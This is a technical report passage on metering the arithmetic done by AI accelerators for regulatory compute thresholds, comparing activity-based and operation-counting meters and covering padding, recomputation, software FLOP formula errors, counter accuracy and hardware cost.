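The counting rules vary more for the ordinary arithmetic units. AMD's *Pipeline metrics* counts a transcendental function, such as a sine or a logarithm, as one operation. An NVIDIA counter described in the forum thread *instruction or operation* leaves out such operations. AMD counts a floating-point multiply-add as two operations but any integer instruction as one per lane. It also counts an instruction that adds two pairs of numbers as one addition, which understates the arithmetic by half.

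A meter's designer must also decide whether to count masked lanes. An ordinary instruction applies to a group of threads, 32 on NVIDIA chips and 64 on these AMD chips, and each thread has its own lane in the arithmetic unit. If only some threads meet a condition in the program, the chip masks the others so that they have no effect. NVIDIA's counters include only the active threads, while AMD's include every lane, even if none is active. If 16 of 64 lanes are active during a multiply-add, counting active lanes gives 32 FLOP and AMD's rule gives 128.

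Intel (2015) gives an example from a real program on one of its processors. A multiply-add instruction that could process eight sets of inputs at once, one per lane, ran 862,280 times. With every lane active, it would have processed 6,898,240 sets, but it processed 5,052,521, or 73% of that.

Masking matters less for matrix instructions. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) explains that all the threads in a warp cooperate on one multiplication, so a meter would naturally count the whole block. However, LLVM's *[MLIR][NVVM] Add tcgen05.mma MLIR Ops (PR #164356)* describes an optional mask on Blackwell that disables some of the output lanes. A meter could ignore the mask and count the full block, which might overstate the work but wouldn't understate it.

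Regulators must also decide whether to count the operations that structured sparsity skips. NVIDIA keeps separate counters for sparse and dense work, so a verifier could apply either rule afterwards.

If the law weights operations by bit length, the total also depends on whether the meter uses the program's number format or the hardware's. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) found that when a program uses one particular instruction, an H100 converts the FP8 inputs to FP16 and multiplies them on its 16-bit hardware. If that instruction performs 4,096 operations, the meter would count the equivalent of 2,048 16-bit operations using the program's format, or 4,096 using the hardware's.

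*Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports a similar surprise with a 4-bit multiplication, which compiled to a different machine instruction than expected. The expected instruction appeared only when the program also used a particular type of scaling. A format table taken from the manual could therefore be wrong unless it has been tested on real chips.

These choices can add up to a large difference even for a very small program. Suppose a program multiplies two 128-by-128 matrices, and half of one matrix is zeros in a pattern that the chip can skip. The program then applies a multiply-add to the 16,384 results, but a condition masks three quarters of the lanes. One reasonable rule counts only the arithmetic that the chip executes on active lanes. Another counts the full multiplication and every lane:

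| Step | Executed, active lanes only | Full size, all lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 2,097,152 | 4,194,304 |
| Multiply-add on the results | 8,192 | 32,768 |
| Total, in FLOP | 2,105,344 | 4,227,072 |

The second total is twice the first, almost entirely because of the skipped zeros. Masking changes the count for the second step fourfold, but that step is less than 1% of the work. If a large training run had the same mix of operations, its total could be 6 × 10^24 FLOP under the first rule and 1.2 × 10^25 under the second. Only the second total is above the EU's threshold. A law that relies on a meter would have to specify the counting rule.

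### Issue or completion

The meter can add an instruction's weight to its total either when the chip issues the instruction (sends it for execution) or when the instruction completes. The two methods give different totals if the chip issues an instruction more than once, as happened on Intel's Sandy Bridge (2011) and Ivy Bridge (2012) processors.

The documentation of PAPI, a software library for reading performance counters, describes a counter that counted some operations more than once. When an instruction had to wait for data that wasn't in the processor's fast cache memory, the processor could issue it again, and the counter went up each time. On STREAM, a benchmark that moves large arrays through memory, the count was 2.8 to 6.5 times the expected number of operations. On optimized matrix multiplication, which seldom has to wait for memory, the error was 1–2%.

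Such a count would be hard to correct afterwards. According to a page from the University of Texas at Austin (2013), the excess depends on the processor's clock rate at that moment and on how often it retries, which varies with the other instructions in the queue, so an accurate correction is unlikely without details of Intel's retry method. Intel disabled the floating-point counters in its next generation, Haswell, and PAPI's documentation expresses the hope that new ones would count operations at completion.

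AMD's manual defines its matrix-instruction counters by instructions issued. Before relying on them, a verifier would want to know whether the chip ever reissues a matrix instruction. Counting at issue includes every instruction that starts, whereas counting at completion could miss arithmetic if the chip abandons an instruction partway through.

### Where to put the counter

A counter inside the matrix unit measures the arithmetic most directly. It records what the hardware does, including any change of number format, regardless of how the programmer described the work. But it misses matrix arithmetic done elsewhere on the chip. *Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* found that Hopper chips turn 4-bit integer matrix instructions into a series of ordinary integer instructions, which run outside the tensor cores (Nvidia's matrix units). The counter would miss these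 operations, although California's threshold includes integer operations.

The instruction scheduler issues both matrix and ordinary instructions to the different units, so a counter there could cover all the arithmetic, but correct weights would matter even more. In a profile posted in the forum thread *Why my kernel only show in some Roofline graph*, about 2% of nearly 3 million executed instructions were matrix instructions, and about 17% were ordinary 32-bit multiply-adds. If each matrix instruction performed 524,288 FLOP, like the FP16 Hopper instruction in the table of weights, the matrix instructions would account for about a thousand times as much arithmetic as the multiply-adds.

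The scheduler's counter would also need a consistent unit. In the forum thread *Doubt regarding definition of "inst_executed" metric*, one NVIDIA counter gave 1.01 billion total instructions for a program, while another gave 28.2 billion 32-bit floating-point instructions alone, because the first counted each instruction once per warp and the second once per thread. A meter that counted instructions per warp but credited each with only one thread's operations could miss 31 of every 32 operations.

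Another approach is to read the programs sent to the chip and calculate how many operations they perform. Intel's Software Development Emulator does something similar for ordinary processors. It decodes floating-point instructions and records how often each one runs. In one of Intel's examples, a multiply-add on eight numbers runs 500 times, for a total of 8 × 2 × 500 = 8,000 FLOP. For four scientific programs, the emulator's totals were 3–10% higher than reference counts from a US computing centre. Intel suggested possible reasons, such as differences in which instructions count as FLOP, but didn't look into the details.

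A verifier can learn things from a program that a hardware total doesn't show, such as the dimensions of the full matrices. But the code alone may not show how often a loop runs or which branch the chip takes, so the verifier also needs a record of the execution. The count also depends on the level of code being examined. NVIDIA notes that one floating-point instruction in the source code can become several machine instructions. Tools that work at a still higher level use formulas for known operations. In the forum thread *Issues on pytorch profiler FLOPs counting with with_flops=True*, a user of the AI framework PyTorch reports that its profiler gave many operations a count of zero.

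A verifier would also need a trusted device to do the reading. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a separate processor that would have access to the accelerator's workload data and could check claims about how developers use their chips. This processor could be part of the AI chip or an addition to existing hardware, for instance as a replacement for the network controller. Petrie and Aarne think attackers would have a much harder time altering signals that stay inside the chip. They also warn that outsiders would struggle to audit monitoring hardware spread throughout the chip, so they suggest putting the processor in a dedicated block with a published design.

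### Checking the counter

A hardware counter can undercount or overcount operations. The University of Maine's *Nehalem PAPI_FP_OPS event* reports that, on an Intel generation before Sandy Bridge, PAPI's standard floating-point count was zero for programs that used an older type of instruction. When PAPI's developers tried to combine several instruction types in one counter on Sandy Bridge, the result looked more like the total number of clock cycles. Another counter included instructions that only moved data.

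Intel's later counters count operations at completion and have been more accurate. *Applying the Roofline model for Deep Learning performance optimizations* (2020) tested them on assembly-language programs whose operations are easy to count by hand, and the counts matched, including for fused multiply-adds. But Weaver, Terpstra and Moore (2021), in *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations*, found that even counts of completed instructions varied from run to run and came out too high on common processors, despite strictly controlled conditions.

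The best evidence on the accuracy of NVIDIA's tensor counters comes from Pedersen and colleagues. They calculated how many operations a matrix multiplication should execute, including padding, from the block sizes in the name of the program that NVIDIA's library had chosen. For one family of programs, the calculation matched the counter to within 1,000 FLOP in every test, a negligible error for a multiplication of two 16,384-by-16,384 matrices, which takes about 8.8 trillion FLOP. They couldn't do this for two other families, because the names didn't include all the block sizes. AMD warns in its manual that its counters are still being validated.

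The obvious test for a meter, a well-optimized matrix multiplication, would have shown an error of only 1–2% on Sandy Bridge, where counts for STREAM could be off by a factor of 6.5. Tests for a secure meter should therefore also include programs that spend most of their time waiting for memory, sparse matrices, and rarely used number formats.

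## Measured gaps between active time, executed operations and required operations

In May 2026, Pedersen and colleagues published what they believe is the first systematic test of how well tensor-core activity tracks the arithmetic in AI workloads. Their measure is called Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU). It multiplies the share of cycles in which the tensor cores are active by the chip's clock rate relative to its maximum:

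OFU = (active cycles / total cycles) × (clock rate / maximum clock rate).

OFU is the per-SM activity bound expressed as a share of what the chip could have done at its rated peak in the same time. The H100 in the earlier example had half its SMs active in half the cycles, at 1,352 MHz. Its OFU is 0.25 × 1,352 / 1,830 = 18.5%, which equals the per-SM reading of 183 trillion FLOP divided by the rated 989 trillion.

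### A tool for finding waste

Pedersen and colleagues built OFU to find wasted chip time at NVIDIA, not to check compliance with a rule. Only about 20% of the workloads on the company's clusters reported their own utilization. Getting the rest to report it would have meant changing hundreds of users' code, whereas the chips already had the counters that OFU needs.

They found one of the problems in the training of a robotics model on 256 H100s, where OFU was lower than expected. Someone had left on a debugging option that made the job run extra checks on ordinary processors whenever the chips exchanged data, and the tensor cores were idle during those checks. Removing the option raised OFU 2.5-fold. An activity meter would have recorded about the same total per training step with or without the option, because it doesn't count idle time.

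An inspector could use OFU without help from the programmers, but would need the cooperation of whoever runs the machines. According to NVIDIA's documentation, reading the counters requires administrator privileges. An administrator can also pause collection for a whole machine, which leaves the readings blank.

The people whose jobs appear in the study also had no reason to hide anything. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the people trying to defeat verification will be well-resourced state actors. The study didn't test attempts to defeat measurement, so its error figures apply only to users who aren't trying to keep the reading low.

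### How much padding adds

The amount of padding, the zeros that fill partly empty tiles, depends on the tile size. If a tile measures T_M by T_N and the software works through the K dimension in steps of T_K, the padded number of rows is

M_eff = ceil(M / T_M) × T_M

where "ceil" means rounding up to the next whole number. N_eff and K_eff follow the same rule. The multiplication requires 2MNK operations, but the chip executes 2 × M_eff × N_eff × K_eff.

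Suppose M, N and K are all 4,100 and the tiles are 128 × 128 × 64. Thirty-two tiles would cover only 4,096 rows, so the software needs 33, and M_eff is 33 × 128 = 4,224. N_eff is the same. K_eff is 65 × 64 = 4,160. This gives

required: 2 × 4,100 × 4,100 × 4,100 = 137.8 billion FLOP

executed: 2 × 4,224 × 4,224 × 4,160 = 148.4 billion FLOP.

The chip executes about 7.7% more than the multiplication requires. If the dimensions were 4,096 instead, there would be no padding at all.

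Newer NVIDIA software can add more padding because it groups tiles into clusters that share memory across SMs and rounds the number of tiles up to a whole number of clusters. With clusters two tiles tall, the 33 rows of tiles in the example would become 34, and the overhead would rise to about 11%. A matrix that fits its tiles exactly can still need this padding.

The tensor cores multiply the padding zeros, so padding raises the reading on both kinds of meter. NVIDIA's matrix multiplication guide includes a timing test on an A100 that forced the software to use tiles 128 columns wide while the result grew from 136 to 256 columns. The running time stayed the same because the chip always processed two columns of tiles. At 136 columns, it executed 1.88 times the required operations. Without this constraint, NVIDIA's library would have used narrower tiles to reduce the waste.

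Pedersen and colleagues measured padding in practice by using Nsight Compute to count the operations executed for square matrices of many sizes, from 128 to 16,384 rows. For matrices with at least 4,096 rows, the overhead averaged 2–3% and reached about 9% when the size was a multiple of 128. For random sizes in that range, it averaged around 5% and reached about 12%. The overhead could exceed 50% for matrices with fewer than 512 rows, but large-model training rarely uses matrices that small.

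Another example in NVIDIA's guide shows that a slightly larger matrix can also leave most of the chip idle. A result with 2,304 rows and 1,536 columns divides into 108 tiles, one for each SM in an A100. Adding eight columns raises the number of tiles to 117. The chip processes 108 of them and then the last nine, leaving 99 SMs idle during the second step. The running time roughly doubles, although the required arithmetic grows by only 0.5%.

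The effect on an activity meter depends on whether it measures each SM separately. With K at 4,096, as in NVIDIA's example, the larger multiplication requires 29.1 billion FLOP, but the chip executes 31.4 billion. A per-SM meter would also read about 31.4 billion if the tensor cores worked at full rate. A meter that counts a cycle whenever any tensor core is busy would read about 58 billion, because it would count the 99 idle SMs as working.

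### Tests on 3,500 multiplications

Pedersen and colleagues then tested how much of the gap between activity and required operations comes from padding. For each of seven combinations of chip and number format, they ran 500 matrix multiplications of random sizes. They repeated each multiplication for five minutes while sampling tensor activity and clock rate 10,000 times a second, then ran it once more under Nsight Compute to count the executed operations.

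For each multiplication, they compared OFU with MFU, which they calculated from 2MNK and the measured speed. They then corrected OFU for padding:

adjusted OFU = OFU × required operations / executed operations.

This correction also makes the experiment a test of the two meter designs. Let B be the activity bound, E the executed operations and R the required operations. If P is the rated peak and t the running time, OFU is B / (P × t) and MFU is R / (P × t). Therefore

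adjusted OFU / MFU = (B × R / E) / R = B / E.

That ratio is the overcount factor. If the adjusted OFU equals MFU, an activity meter and a counting meter would give the same total.

The table gives the average size of the error, in percentage points of utilization, before and after the correction:

| Chip and format | Average error of OFU | Average error of adjusted OFU | Adjusted OFU within 2 points |
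|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.90 | 0.06 | 100% |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 | 99% |
| H100, FP8 | 1.58 | 0.07 | 100% |
| GB200, FP16 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 100% |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 | 100% |
| GB200, FP8 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 100% |
| GB200, NVFP4 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 95% |

On the H100, padding accounts for nearly all of the error in FP16 and FP8. If a multiplication runs at 60% of peak, an error of 0.06 percentage points means the two meters differ by 0.1%, so the tensor cores do almost the maximum number of operations in each active cycle. The overcount factor for matrix multiplications with NVIDIA's library on an H100 is therefore close to 1, compared with 1.25 in the earlier example.

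The H100's TF32 results were a little worse. About 1% of those multiplications were still off by more than 5 points after the correction, so a low average error doesn't rule out larger individual errors.

The researchers also knew which number format each multiplication used and calculated its MFU from that format's peak throughput. A meter with a single counter for all formats would still overstate the work done in slower formats.

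The GB200 speed comparison described earlier also tested OFU. For matrices with at least 4,096 rows, the speedup of NVFP4 over TF32 implied by OFU was 6.75 times, 11% above the measured 6.10. The excess was 7% for FP8 and 4% for BF16. Pedersen and colleagues regard this as close agreement, which is fair for a monitoring tool. But the excess was larger in shorter formats, which may mean that active cycles contain less useful arithmetic in those formats. Scaling factors could be one reason, since Pedersen and colleagues estimate that a typical NVFP4 tile needs 12 blocks of them and an FP8 tile needs three. All three speedups are relative to TF32, so an error in the TF32 reading could also have contributed.

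### The missing point on the GB200

On the GB200, OFU was about one percentage point too low after the correction for padding. In FP8, the correction increased the average error from 0.64 to 0.70. Before the correction, padding had raised the reading while something else lowered it, and the two errors partly cancelled.

A one-point gap is a problem for an upper bound, though it hardly matters to someone looking for inefficient jobs. By the formula above, an adjusted OFU below MFU means that the activity bound was smaller than the number of operations executed, which should be impossible. In the study's clock-sampling test, a GB200 ran 16-bit multiplications at an OFU of about 55%, so one point is 1.8% of the total. With that error, a training run that executed 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP would be measured at about 9.9 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold.

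Pedersen and colleagues think the likely cause is overhead from sampling the counters 10,000 times a second. If so, a secure meter that kept a running total on the chip could avoid the problem. However, they sampled the H100 at the same rate, and its FP16 and FP8 errors almost vanished after the correction. Sampling can therefore fully explain the problem only if it affects the GB200 differently.

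Another possible cause is that the tensor cores ran slightly faster than the SM clock that the researchers measured, which would make OFU too low. NVIDIA hasn't published a separate tensor-core clock rate for the GB200. An incorrect maximum clock rate wouldn't explain the gap, because OFU and MFU both use that rate and it cancels out in their ratio. The activity counter could also be missing some busy cycles, and a secure meter with the same flaw would undercount too. The study doesn't test any of these explanations.

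A regulator could add a safety margin to the reading. All 2,000 adjusted GB200 figures were within 5 percentage points of MFU, so at 55% utilization a 10% margin would have covered every test. But that margin would be based on a sample of ordinary multiplications, and someone could look for a workload with a larger error. It wouldn't be a guaranteed limit like the one set by the most operations an SM can do in a cycle.

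### Real training jobs

Pedersen and colleagues also collected OFU for 608 training jobs that an NVIDIA research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025. The jobs came from 26 users and ran on 8 to 5,888 chips. The training software, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, calculated MFU from each model's design and training speed. Because nobody counted the operations that the chips executed, the comparison is between activity and the software's estimate of the required operations, and it can't isolate the overcount factor.

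Average MFU was 25.1% and average OFU was 25.0%, but the two figures for a single job differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, with large differences in both directions. Their correlation was r = 0.53, where 1 means that they rise and fall together in a perfect straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

Megatron-LM had miscounted the model's operations in 82 of the jobs, and excluding those jobs raises the correlation to r = 0.78. The researchers found the miscounts by investigating the jobs where MFU and OFU disagreed most, and removing the largest disagreements tends to raise a correlation whatever their cause. The faults they found in the software's formula were a good reason to exclude these jobs, but MFU and OFU still differed by more than 10 points in 16.7% of the remaining jobs.

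The paper concludes that large disagreements consistently came from the software. That fits the cases the researchers describe, but they don't explain all the others. For example, they give no reason for the average gap of 12.2 points among the 48 jobs that used 16 chips, which had an average MFU of 23.8%.

Agreement was better for the largest jobs, which matter most for training thresholds. In the groups that used 768 chips or more, the average gap ranged from 0.3 to 4.1 points, or about 2% to 12% of their average MFU.

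OFU and MFU matched most closely in the month-long training run on 6,144 GB200s. Their correlation at individual moments was only 0.718, because the clock readings were snapshots and the workload sometimes changed briefly. The correlation rose to 0.977 when the researchers averaged both figures over each of the run's 174 jobs. On average, OFU and MFU were within one percentage point of each other, both when the run mixed number formats and when it used BF16 alone.

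A regulator would need averages over long periods, since a training threshold applies to the total number of operations. However, all 174 jobs belonged to one training run, so the result comes from repeated measurements of a single project. A high correlation also doesn't show that a meter has the right scale, since a meter that always recorded half the true number of operations would have a correlation of 1 with the true figure.

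### Errors in software formulas

The study's most striking differences came from the software's figures. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains that MFU depends only on the model's architecture and its measured speed, so software can calculate it without access to the hardware. But someone has to write a formula for the number of operations in each type of layer and update it for new designs.

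Pedersen and colleagues describe three jobs, including the 288-chip one mentioned earlier, in which the formula didn't match what the chips were doing:

| Training job | MFU reported | OFU measured | MFU after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, 288 H100s | 54.27% | 25.58% | 18.45% |
| 8-billion-parameter hybrid model, H100s | 24.51% | 15.56% | 17.8–18.0% (later runs of a similar model) |
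| 8-billion-parameter image and video model, 256 GB200s | 26% | 34% | 33% |

The job on 288 chips trained a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks called experts and sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of them. The experts in this model worked on a compressed version of the data. *LatentMoE* (2026) describes such a design, in which one matrix shrinks the list of numbers that represents each token, the experts process the shorter list, and another matrix expands the result back to the original length.

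The model on 288 chips shrank each list from 2,048 numbers to 512, but Megatron-LM calculated the experts' matrix multiplications as if they used all 2,048. This made its estimate for the experts four times too high. Its estimates for other parts of the model were unaffected, so the total was about three times too high.

Correcting the formula to include the shrinking and expanding steps lowered MFU to 18.45%, so the software's error was larger than it had appeared from the original comparison with OFU. OFU was still 1.39 times the corrected MFU, a much larger gap than the few percent that padding adds to large matrices. Recomputation, or heavier padding in the experts' smaller matrices, could account for some of the difference, but Pedersen and colleagues don't say how much either contributed.

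The hybrid model alternated between several kinds of layer, but the software treated them all as standard layers until the team gave each kind its own formula. Later runs of a similar model on 1,536 chips had an MFU of 17.8–18.0% and an OFU of 18.5–18.7%, a relative difference of only 3–4%.

Other software has needed similar corrections. NVIDIA's *flops utils*, which documents a newer set of formulas, has separate rules for experts that use compressed data and for parts of the model that use the full width. It also notes that each expert in the Nemotron model family has two matrices instead of the usual three. A formula that assumed three would overstate the experts' work by half. NVIDIA's *Changelog* for another training package lists a correction to the FLOP calculation for Nemotron.

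A formula can also be wrong for a standard transformer. *Performance metrics*, from the documentation for Google's MaxText training package, describes an error in MaxText's old formula for attention, the step that relates each token to others in the text. The formula counted every pair of tokens, but in a language model, attention normally relates each token only to earlier ones, which halves the number of pairs.

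The effect of that error grew with the length of the text. At 8,000 tokens, attention makes up around 10% of the operations, so doubling its count would have added 5–10% to the total. At 128,000 tokens, the share can be about 90%, and the old formula would have given nearly twice the correct total. The developers later had to update the formula again for models that restrict attention to nearby tokens.

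These mistakes all overstated the amount of arithmetic, but a future one could understate it. If a new type of layer needed more operations than the formula assumed, the software would report too low a total, and a regulator who saw only the company's calculation couldn't tell. A meter avoids this problem because its reading doesn't depend on a description of the model's architecture.

### Recomputation

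The image and video model's reported MFU of 26%, by contrast, was arguably correct. It differed from OFU because the chips did some arithmetic twice.

Each training step has a forward pass, which calculates the model's output, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change the model's parameters. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory. Activation checkpointing stores only some of these results and recalculates the rest during the backward pass.

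If the forward pass takes F operations, the backward pass takes about 2F, for a total of about 3F. Recalculating the whole forward pass adds another F, so the chips execute about 4F, a third more than the model requires. Increasing an MFU of 26% by a third would give just under 35%. The researchers' corrected figure was 33%, within one percentage point of the measured OFU of 34%.

The usual definition of MFU deliberately leaves out recomputation, although Pedersen and colleagues present it as something the software's formula had missed. According to MaxText, including recomputation would make utilization a poor guide to efficiency, since a program could score higher just by doing more arithmetic to get the same result. Recent technical reports follow this convention. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for the main part of its pre-training, excluding recomputation.

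Both meter designs would include recomputation, because the tensor cores do the work again. A training run that required 8 × 10^24 FLOP would execute about 1.07 × 10^25 if it recalculated every forward pass. A company could therefore correctly calculate a total below the EU's threshold while accurate meters on its chips gave a total above it. If the law set its limit in required operations, a verifier could not compare the reading with the limit without knowing how much recomputation took place.

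Even without recomputation and padding, developers have to decide which operations count as required. *Innata-0* (2026), a technical report on an AI system for robots, gives two MFU figures for the same 677 training updates. The figure is 25.28% for the main model alone and 31.04% with a second network that processes data for the main model but isn't itself being trained. Including the second network raises the number of required operations by 23%. Both figures are calculated from a sample of the work on one chip. A meter that counts executed operations would include the second network's operations under either definition.

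The gap can be wider in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and then learns from how well they score. *ThunderSync* (2026) describes a way to speed up this kind of training. Its main efficiency figure covers only the chips that update the model, and leaves out the operations used to generate the answers and to score them with a separate teacher model. Meters on all the chips would record those operations too.

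## Circuitry and verification effort each meter needs

An activity meter has fewer parts than a counting meter, but neither would take up much of a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The two differ more in how much an outsider has to check before trusting the reading.

### The parts of each meter

| Task | Activity meter | Counting meter |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the work | Busy signal from each SM's tensor cores | Detector for every type of matrix instruction |
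| Work out its size | One stored peak, in FLOP per cycle | Decoder for block size and number format, and a table of weights |
| Keep a total | Counter that goes up by one | Adder that can add any weight in the table |
| Cover the whole chip | Sum of the SMs' cycle counts | Sum of the SMs' operation totals |
| Protect the total | Secure storage, signing key, no user reset | The same |

The chip can sign the number of active cycles and leave the verifier to multiply it by peak throughput later. The verifier can then correct a wrong peak figure without changing the hardware. A meter that counts operations could also leave the verifier to apply the weight for each type of instruction, but the chip would then need a separate counter for every type.

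The counting meter also needs a more complicated adder. An SM in an NVIDIA chip has four sub-partitions, and the older kinds of tensor instruction run on each one separately. Several could therefore start in the same cycle, so the meter would need either an adder that takes up to four weights at once or four separate totals.

The register for the final total would be about the same size in both designs. On a continuously active H100, a 64-bit total of SM cycles would overflow after about 2.4 years, and a 64-bit total of operations, counted in units of 512 FLOP, would overflow after 110 days. Adding three bits to the operation counter would make it last about as long as the cycle counter.

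An activity meter that keeps a separate count for each number format also needs some decoding, but it stores only one peak throughput per format, whereas a counting meter needs a weight for every block size in every format.

An even simpler meter leaves out the busy signal and counts every clock cycle. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes firmware that would let a chip run only for a licensed number of cycles. It uses cycles partly because all AI chips can already keep track of them, and partly because a chip probably has several clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering. An allowance of 1.85 × 10^16 cycles would limit one H100 to 10^22 FLOP in a 16-bit format, and would last 117 days at 1,830 MHz. The drawback is that cycles spent waiting for data would use up the allowance as fast as cycles spent on arithmetic.

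### Protecting the total

Much of the security work is the same for both meters. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a cryptographic module can correctly sign a false number if someone has corrupted its input. Designers therefore have to protect the whole path from the SMs to the module that signs the total, as well as the module itself.

They also suggest that a small cryptography module and secure meters might be enough. The alternative, a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of the chip that can run whole programs. It would be more flexible, but the extra encryption could slow down AI workloads.

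The two designs differ slightly in how they could handle a power cut. Besides the store of charge that powers a final save, O'Gara and colleagues mention adding a set amount to the total whenever the chip starts. If the chip saved its total once an hour, that amount would have to cover an hour of work at full speed, or 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP for an H100 in a 16-bit format. This suits an activity meter, whose reading is an upper bound anyway, but it would make a counting meter less accurate with every restart.

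### How much silicon

Published figures for related circuits give a rough idea of how much circuitry a meter would need. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which stops part of the chip from working unless it has a valid licence. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the chip. This estimate is based on transistor counts, not measurements of a finished layout.

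*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites this figure under on-chip metering, but the block enforces a usage allowance rather than counting FLOPs. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence and falls by one with each operation the block controls. That operation could be adding numbers or sending a packet of data left or right, so the allowance doesn't measure how much arithmetic the chip has done.

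Most of the 40,000 transistors are for checking the signatures on licences, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. Petrie's block needs only a public key to do this, so an attacker who takes it apart finds no secret. A meter would need cryptographic circuits too, but it has to produce signatures, so it must keep a private key on the chip. Anyone who extracted that key could forge readings.

For another comparison, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) designed circuits that slow down AI workloads by restricting a chip's memory system. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, they estimate that these circuits would add fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, each of which stores one bit, and they consider this negligible for an AI chip.

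The two meters would need counters of similar size. A 48-bit cycle counter in each of an H100's 132 SMs would use 6,336 flip-flops, and a 64-bit operation total in each SM would use 8,448. Neither figure includes the adders, wiring, weight table or security circuits. The 48-bit counters would overflow after about 43 hours of constant activity, so the chip would have to collect their values before then.

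Ma and colleagues chose to throttle memory partly because changing the arithmetic pipeline is expensive and affects other workloads. They also reused well-understood circuits to reduce circuit area and the cost of design and verification. A meter only has to observe the pipeline, but the same reasoning favours building it from signals the chip already produces.

### What an auditor has to check

Most of the extra checking for a counting meter would go into the table of weights, which has to cover many cases. The thread *Tensor Core Flops* lists 20 operation counters for a gaming chip from the A100's generation. Six of them are totals of other counters, which leaves 14 distinct kinds of tensor work, such as dense FP16 multiplication with FP32 results. Newer chips have added 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats. Each kind of work can also come in several block sizes, and every size needs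 its own weight.

For each entry, the auditor would have to check that the meter recognises the instruction and adds the right number of operations. On Blackwell, where one instruction can run on two SMs, the auditor would also have to check that the meter counts the work on both exactly once. The auditor would have to repeat much of this for the next generation of chips.

A weight can easily go out of date. In the forum thread *Why the Compute Throughput's value is different from the actual Performance*, a user who had found a tutorial that multiplied the number of tensor instructions by 512 asked whether this was specific to the V100 and should be 4,096 on an A100. Under the 2MNK rule, 4,096 is correct for the instruction in question. A meter that still used 512 would report an eighth of the arithmetic, and less than a thousandth for the 524,288-FLOP instruction on an H100.

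The busy signal has changed much less between generations. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread about two similarly named tensor counters, NVIDIA chips now have three families of tensor instructions. The oldest works on a single warp, Hopper's on a group of warps, and Blackwell's on one or two larger blocks of threads. All three do their arithmetic in matrix units in the SM's sub-partitions, and the same tensor-cycle counter covers all three.

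That signal also makes the counters easy to test. Hopper's and Blackwell's own instructions use all four sub-partitions at once, so a test program that uses only those instructions should produce four matching tensor-cycle counts. If the counts differ, something is wrong with the counters.

An auditor still has to know what each counter covers. The user who started that thread couldn't tell from NVIDIA's descriptions how the two counters differed. One covers the matrix units, and the other covers Blackwell's new control unit, which also handles instructions that do no matrix arithmetic. The auditor also has to use the right clock speed. Pedersen and colleagues report that 64-bit tensor instructions on an H100 run at up to 1,980 MHz, while the shorter formats stop at 1,830 MHz. A cycle counter limited to 1,830 MHz could therefore miss some active cycles in 64-bit work.

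The simpler meter saves more verification effort when the auditor has access to the circuit design. The auditor could then trace the busy signal to the matrix units and check it once. An auditor who could only run programs on finished chips would have to try every type of instruction with either meter, because the busy signal might fail to stay on for one of them.

Small circuits are also better suited to formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. O'Gara and colleagues call this one of the main advantages of small cryptographic modules, but warn that such certainty may be hard to achieve. An activity counter would be simpler than those modules.

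### Counters on today's chips

NVIDIA and AMD chips already have operation counters, which weakens the argument that an activity meter saves silicon. Pedersen and colleagues used NVIDIA's counters to correct their utilization estimates for padding. If a chip already has these circuits, the simpler activity meter mainly saves auditing effort.

Existing operation counters aren't ready for continuous use. NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* explains that a chip can collect only a limited number of hardware counters at once. This is one reason programmers often have to run a program repeatedly to measure it, which would be impractical for a training run that lasts months. A counting meter would need dedicated counters for every kind of work it measures.

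Tensor activity is closer to what a meter needs, since data centres already collect it continuously. Pedersen and colleagues say this has no runtime overhead, while tools such as Nsight Compute noticeably slow the program. But the readings can have gaps. According to NVIDIA, some metrics can't be collected together on some chips, so the monitoring software switches between them and estimates each one from samples. For example, a V100 can't measure SM activity and tensor activity at the same time. NVIDIA also warns that a metric on one generation of chips may not exist on another.

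AMD's chips have a busy-cycle counter for the matrix unit, but some of their other cycle counters track wavefronts, AMD's groups of 64 threads. One counter in AMD's documentation increases every cycle by the number of wavefronts waiting for memory, so ten waiting wavefronts add ten to the count each cycle. The "active cycles" in this set also describe wavefronts, so they would be the wrong input for an activity bound.

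Tenstorrent, another maker of AI chips, provides less that a meter could use. Tenstorrent's *Metrics* lists counters for the commands and programs sent to the chip's cores, but none for arithmetic operations. Reading these counters resets them, so an operator could erase almost the entire count by reading them just before an inspector did. Another metric gives the share of time that the cores were executing work, which resembles the loosest meaning of "active", but it works only if the running program enables the feature behind it.

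### What detailed counters reveal

Counters can also leak information about the work a chip is doing. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips have a confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's code and data from whoever operates the servers. According to a white paper from NVIDIA, the full version of this mode disables the performance counters because someone could use them to infer what the chip is doing. A separate development mode keeps the encryption but enables the counters so programmers can tune their software. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* state that profiling tools such as Nsight don't work in a mode that protects several chips together.

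A verifier who relied on today's performance counters would lose access to them whenever a customer used full confidential mode. A secure meter would have to keep working in that mode without revealing much about the workload.

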